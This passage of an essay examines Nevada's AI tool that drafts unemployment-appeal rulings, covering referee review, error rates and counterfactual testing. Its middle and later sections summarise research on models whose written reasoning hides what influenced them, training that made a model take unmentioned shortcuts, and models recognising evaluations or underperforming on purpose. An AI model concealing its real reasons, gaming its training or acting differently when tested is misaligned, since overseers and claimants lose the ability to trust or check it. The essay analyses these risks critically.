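2. Software transcribes the hearing and passes the transcript to the tool along with the documents in the case.
3. The tool retrieves the laws and past cases that seem relevant.
4. It drafts a decision to approve, refuse or modify the claim, with an analysis.
5. The referee checks the draft and the law it cites, then signs or revises it. If she revises it, the department investigates the disagreement.

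Accounts differ on how long the referee spends checking a draft. In May 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said that the tool produced a draft in two minutes and the referee checked it in another three to five. In March 2026 a spokesperson put the human review at ten to thirty minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Writing a ruling without the tool takes from ten minutes to several hours, so a review of ten minutes or more would save no time in the simplest cases. A five-minute review would be very quick for a complicated case, because a hearing can last five hours and the referee could not reread the transcript in that time, though she was at the hearing and may notice if the draft misstates something important.

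It is also unclear when the department started using the tool. Stanfield described it as already running in May 2025. The department's entry for a national award that year, *Transforming Public Service* (Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, 2025), claimed that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75%. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the department had been testing the tool on old appeals and would start using it in the coming weeks. By September the department had begun using it, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). Most likely, regular use began in the spring or summer of 2026 and the earlier claims described trials.

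People working without the tool seem to have cleared most of the backlog, although Stanfield credited the tool. The backlog had once exceeded 40,000 appeals, but the department's director, Christopher Sewell, told Gizmodo in September 2024, before the tool's planned launch, that fewer than 5,000 were left.

The contract requires the tool to be right in 90% of cases, in the judgement of state workers. Sewell wants it to do somewhat better. In tests it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to take in all the documents, and he says the department has fixed both problems. If 10% of drafts are wrong and referees catch a share *c* of them, then:

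share of rulings that are wrong = 10% × (1 − *c*)

If the AI drafts were wrong in 1,000 of every 10,000 appeals, referees who caught four in five of the wrong drafts would issue 200 wrong rulings, and those who caught one in five would issue 800. The department does not appear to have published an error rate for rulings that referees write themselves, so even 800 might not be worse than before.

### What the referee has to do

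A factual mistake in a ruling is hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If the referee signs a draft containing an invented fact, the claimant may be unable to get it corrected. The referee's few minutes of review are therefore the main protection against invented facts, which language models are known to produce.

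Carmona's colleague Morgan Shah argued that the tool saves time only if the review is cursory. This is a little overstated, because a careful person can often check a ruling faster than she can write one. But the department is counting on large savings, and a referee who keeps rewriting drafts will fall behind her colleagues. A department could also be acting in good faith when it discourages revisions, since bail judges who overrode an algorithm mostly did worse than the algorithm.

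In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the law professor Pasquale (2025) thinks that an official who signs a ruling should have thought through the arguments herself, even if the ruling is accurate. His best authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that First Nations women considered sacred. A government minister had relied on a summary of the submissions he had received about the land, and the judges held that he had to consider the submissions themselves. Otherwise, one judge wrote, he was considering "someone else's view of them".

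A Nevada referee is in a better position than that minister because she has heard the witnesses. She can still fail in the way Pasquale fears if she reads the model's analysis before forming her own. British and Australian courts can overturn a decision when an official has relied on technology instead of using her own discretion, but American law has no such doctrine. It mostly requires an agency to explain its decisions, and a language model makes those explanations easy to write.

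A signed ruling doesn't show how much thought went into it. Another law professor, Adam Samaha, has considered "thoughtfulness audits" to find out, but he doubts they would work well, partly because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify. The department could run a simple version by mixing deliberately wrong drafts into the referees' work and counting how many they sign, provided it withdrew those rulings before sending them out.

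The department could also count how many of the tool's drafts referees change. If one draft in ten is wrong, careful referees should be changing about one in ten. A much lower rate would mean that the tool had improved since the tests or that referees were missing its mistakes. The department planned to investigate every disagreement between a referee and the tool, so it should already have the records.

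### Reasons that leave out the cause

Suppose a woman leaves her job to care for her sick father and the state refuses her benefits. She appeals, and the ruling says she lost because she never asked her employer for leave. She finds an email proving that she did ask. But the AI's recommendation may have depended on something the ruling does not mention, such as a transcription error, a hostile remark by her employer, or a superficial resemblance to past cases in the database. If so, correcting the stated reason would not change the recommendation, and she would not know what else to challenge.

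In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often this happens in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

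In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened with 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. So a model that hardly ever contradicts itself on simple factual questions can still fail to mention something in its prompt that influenced its answer. Unemployment hearings contain many such influences, because each side is trying to persuade the referee.

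Training can make the omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google used a penalty to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, but mistakenly applied it to the model's written reasoning. The reasoning then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

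Nevada could create a similar pressure by accident. According to the department's award entry, referees' decisions and feedback will be used to refine the tool. If that feedback mostly records whether a referee accepted a draft, it will favour drafts that referees find convincing, which may be wrong or may not give the real grounds for the recommendation.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in 2025, however, that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it in writing, the models' reasoning usually showed that they had used it. A model's written reasoning might therefore show how it decided a long, complicated appeal more accurately than how it answered a quiz question. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning,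 so this advantage may be shrinking.

None of these studies tested a system that decides benefits, and Google had not said in 2024 which of its models Nevada would use. The studies examined reasoning that a model writes before answering, whereas a claimant sees only the finished ruling. That ruling is further removed from the process that produced the recommendation, because it is written to justify the result to the claimant and perhaps to a court. The studies show that good reasons are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but they do not give an error rate for Nevada's system.

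Human referees can also give reasons that aren't their real ones. A referee may dislike a witness and then write a ruling that relies only on the documents. Courts generally judge a ruling by its stated reasons and the evidence, not by what the referee was thinking, and if those reasons are sound, the claimant has arguably lost fairly. This argument works well for a single case but is weaker for a tool that drafts rulings for a whole state. If the tool gives too much weight to employers' testimony, thousands of claimants could be refused because of the same hidden fault, with explanations that differ but are each reasonable. Comparing their rulings would make the fault harder to find, because the explanations would suggest different causes.

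### What could replace the source code

The hidden function in New York's DNA software was a written rule that an expert could read. A language model's behaviour depends instead on billions of unlabelled numerical weights. Google's code for running the model consists mostly of instructions for multiplying those numbers, and it would look the same whether the model treated claimants fairly or not.

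Some parts of Nevada's tool are still readable. People had to write the prompt that tells the model how to analyse an appeal, and choose which laws and past cases to put in the database and how to search them. An instruction to treat a missed deadline as decisive would be as plain as New York's 0.97 rule, and a claimant's lawyer could understand it without a programmer. A trade-secret claim over such instructions would also be weak, since they amount to a public agency's guidance on how to decide cases.

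For everything that nobody can read, a claimant needs to know exactly what the tool did in her case and to be able to run it again:

| Record | What it would let her check |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |
| Full prompt | Whether the instructions misstate the law |
| Retrieved laws and cases | Whether the tool relied on the wrong ones |
| Hearing recording, transcript and documents | Whether the tool received the evidence correctly |
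| First draft and the referee's changes, with times | What the referee contributed |
| Access to a running copy | Whether different facts would change the recommendation |

The version matters because companies replace their models often. In 2024 Gizmodo cited test results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by October 2026 Google was publishing safety reports on Gemini 4. If a claimant's case takes two years to reach a court, the model that drafted her ruling may no longer be available. Matthew Dahl, who has studied errors in legal AI tools, warned that it is not easy to take a snapshot of such a model's decision-making and examine it later. A log can preserve the model's inputs and outputs, but it cannot show what the model would have produced if one fact had been different. The department or Google would have to keep the old model running to test that.

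Stewart would require an organization to test altered inputs on the version of the system that made the decision, and to keep logs for three years. If the evidence was missing, the burden would shift to the organization, much as a court may infer that documents a party failed to preserve were unfavorable to it. Nevada's agreement with Google would need to provide for this from the start, because the department cannot preserve a model that only Google can run.

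### Fifty altered applications

Under Stewart's proposal, "counterfactual interrogation", a person who receives an adverse decision that depended materially on an algorithm could ask within 30 days for access to a testing copy of it. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her own case and see the results, but not the model's weights or training data. She would choose which changes to test, whereas the company chooses which changes to report in the explanations that the Dun & Bradstreet judges suggested.

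In his worked example, an employer's screening program rejects Maria, a 58-year-old applicant, because she scores 0.42 and the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Using a different name raises her original score to 0.58, which still fails. She now has good evidence, without seeing any code, that the program penalizes something associated with her age.

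Any one of four results would give her grounds for an appeal:

1. A change turns a rejection into an acceptance, or the reverse.
2. A change moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, for example from the 23rd percentile to the 41st.
3. Her ranking is within 10 points of the cut-off, and a change moves it by more than 5.
4. At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for words associated with age.

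Maria could still lose, because the employer might be able to justify the difference. Changing only the graduation year can produce an odd application, in which a woman seems to have held professional jobs for nearly twenty years before finishing her degree. The program might be reacting to recent training rather than age. But the employer, which can examine its own system, would have to show this, so Maria would not have to prove discrimination without access to it.

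Stewart wants the same rule for systems that only advise a human. If a small change reverses the recommendation, the organization would have to explain why, even if an employee says she reached the same conclusion independently. This rule would cover Nevada's referees. His percentile tests would not work there because the tool recommends an outcome rather than ranking people, but he suggests the first and fourth tests for such systems. His list of fields that should get full access includes criminal justice, healthcare, employment, housing and credit, but not government benefits.

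A Nevada claimant would benefit most from testing the stated reason. The woman who looked after her father could add her email to the file and run the case again. If the tool now recommended approval, she would have a strong argument that the email mattered. If it still recommended refusal but the new draft gave a different reason, she would know that the first reason had not been decisive and what else she had to answer. The refusal could still be right, since there may be two good grounds for it. Chen and colleagues used the same method to detect hints that the explanations left out, changing the input and comparing the answer with the explanation.

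### Random variation

A language model can give different answers to the same input, because it usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose the tool recommends refusal in 90% of runs on a particular file and approval in the other 10%. A claimant makes twenty changes that have no real effect, such as spelling her employer's name differently, and runs each version once. The chance that at least one of them produces an approval is:

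1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Under the first of the four tests, she would almost certainly have grounds for an appeal even though none of her changes mattered. The fourth test is harder to pass by luck, but if a harmless change is equally likely to raise or lower a result, three such changes in a row will all fit the suspected pattern one time in eight.

The remedy is to repeat each test. If she runs the original file and an altered file 25 times each, a fall in refusals from about 23 to 12 is very unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 23 to 20 could easily be. That single comparison uses all 50 queries Stewart's limit allows. He expects a standard set of changes to take 10 to 15 queries, which would become 250 to 375 at 25 runs each. His limit suits a conventional scoring program, which gives the same answer every time, much better than a language model. He describes the limit as adjustable and would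 have the testing system report confidence intervals, so a regulator could count alterations instead of runs and make the organization do the repeating.

Random variation also counts as a finding. If the system refuses the same file in 60% of runs and approves it in 40%, the outcome of the claimant's draft depended largely on luck. The referee should know that before she reads the draft, because it would be worded just as confidently whether it refused or approved the claim.

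### Gaming by applicants and by organizations

Organizations worry that applicants would use the tests to learn how to beat a system. The fifty queries allowed to each person reveal little about a complicated model. Cynthia Rudin had far more data on COMPAS and still could not work out its formula. But a thousand claimants who shared their results would have 50,000 queries. Lawyers could find phrases that the tool responds well to and coach their clients to use them at the hearing.

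A stricter limit would solve this only by making the tests much less useful, because pooling results is how claimants could discover a fault that affects all of them. It would make more sense to treat a winning phrase as a defect in the tool, since the department should want to know if two truthful accounts of the same facts lead to different rulings. For fraud detection, where disclosure could help people make false claims, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. He also notes that fair housing groups in the United States have tested landlords since 1968, despite similar fears of gaming.

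The organization has more opportunity to cheat than the applicant because it runs the testing copy and could make it behave better than the real system. Some carmakers did something similar with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests with unusual alterations, that logs record any difference between test and normal processing, and that organizations be penalized for treating the two differently. A simple check would be to submit the unaltered file to the testing copy. If the real system refused the claim but the testing copy nearly always approves it, the two probably differ.

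### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in tests even if nobody set it up to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Developers still treat this as an unsolved problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

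Needham and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test, not whether they act differently in one. An altered benefits file is also much harder to recognize than a typical safety test, because it is a real case with one fact changed. The risk of recognition is greater when the change is clumsy, such as a sentence in a transcript that contradicts the rest of the testimony. The department could reduce this risk by sending altered files through the same software as real appeals, with the same prompt and no label marking them as tests, and not issuing the resulting drafts. A regulator could then compare the results with real rulings in similar cases. If test files consistently did better, something about the testing would be wrong, even if nobody could say whether the model or the organization was responsible.

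### A tool that agrees with its referees

Changing a system's inputs can show what it responds to, but not whether it should. A patient testing Impact Pro could have changed his race on the form without affecting his score, because the model did not use race. Changing his medical bills would have changed the score, as the developers intended. The test would have found no obvious fault, even though the score predicted the wrong thing.

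Nevada's tool could have a similar fault. It draws on past appeal decisions, and under the contract a draft counts as correct when state workers agree with it. The tool is therefore designed to reproduce what Nevada's referees would decide, which is close to what the law requires only if the referees apply the law properly. If they had been too strict for years with people who left work to care for relatives, the tool could learn to be equally strict and still pass its accuracy tests. A claimant who altered her file to test the tool would find that it treated all such cases alike.

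To find that fault, a legal expert who had not worked for the department would need to check a sample of rulings, and nobody appears to have done this. In 2024, the department planned to have a committee check the live system every quarter for invented content and bias. Two years later, according to Nevada Current, nobody had reviewed cases in which the system had failed or staff had trusted it too much. Lawmakers had heard from people who were refused benefits and could not reach a human during the appeals process.

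The department can use the tool without claimants' consent, and Bryan Driscoll, a consultant, wrote in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that it was unclear whether claimants would be told about it. State senator Dina Neal wants an audit and is backing a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions. The legislature will take up the bill after its session begins on 1 February 2027.
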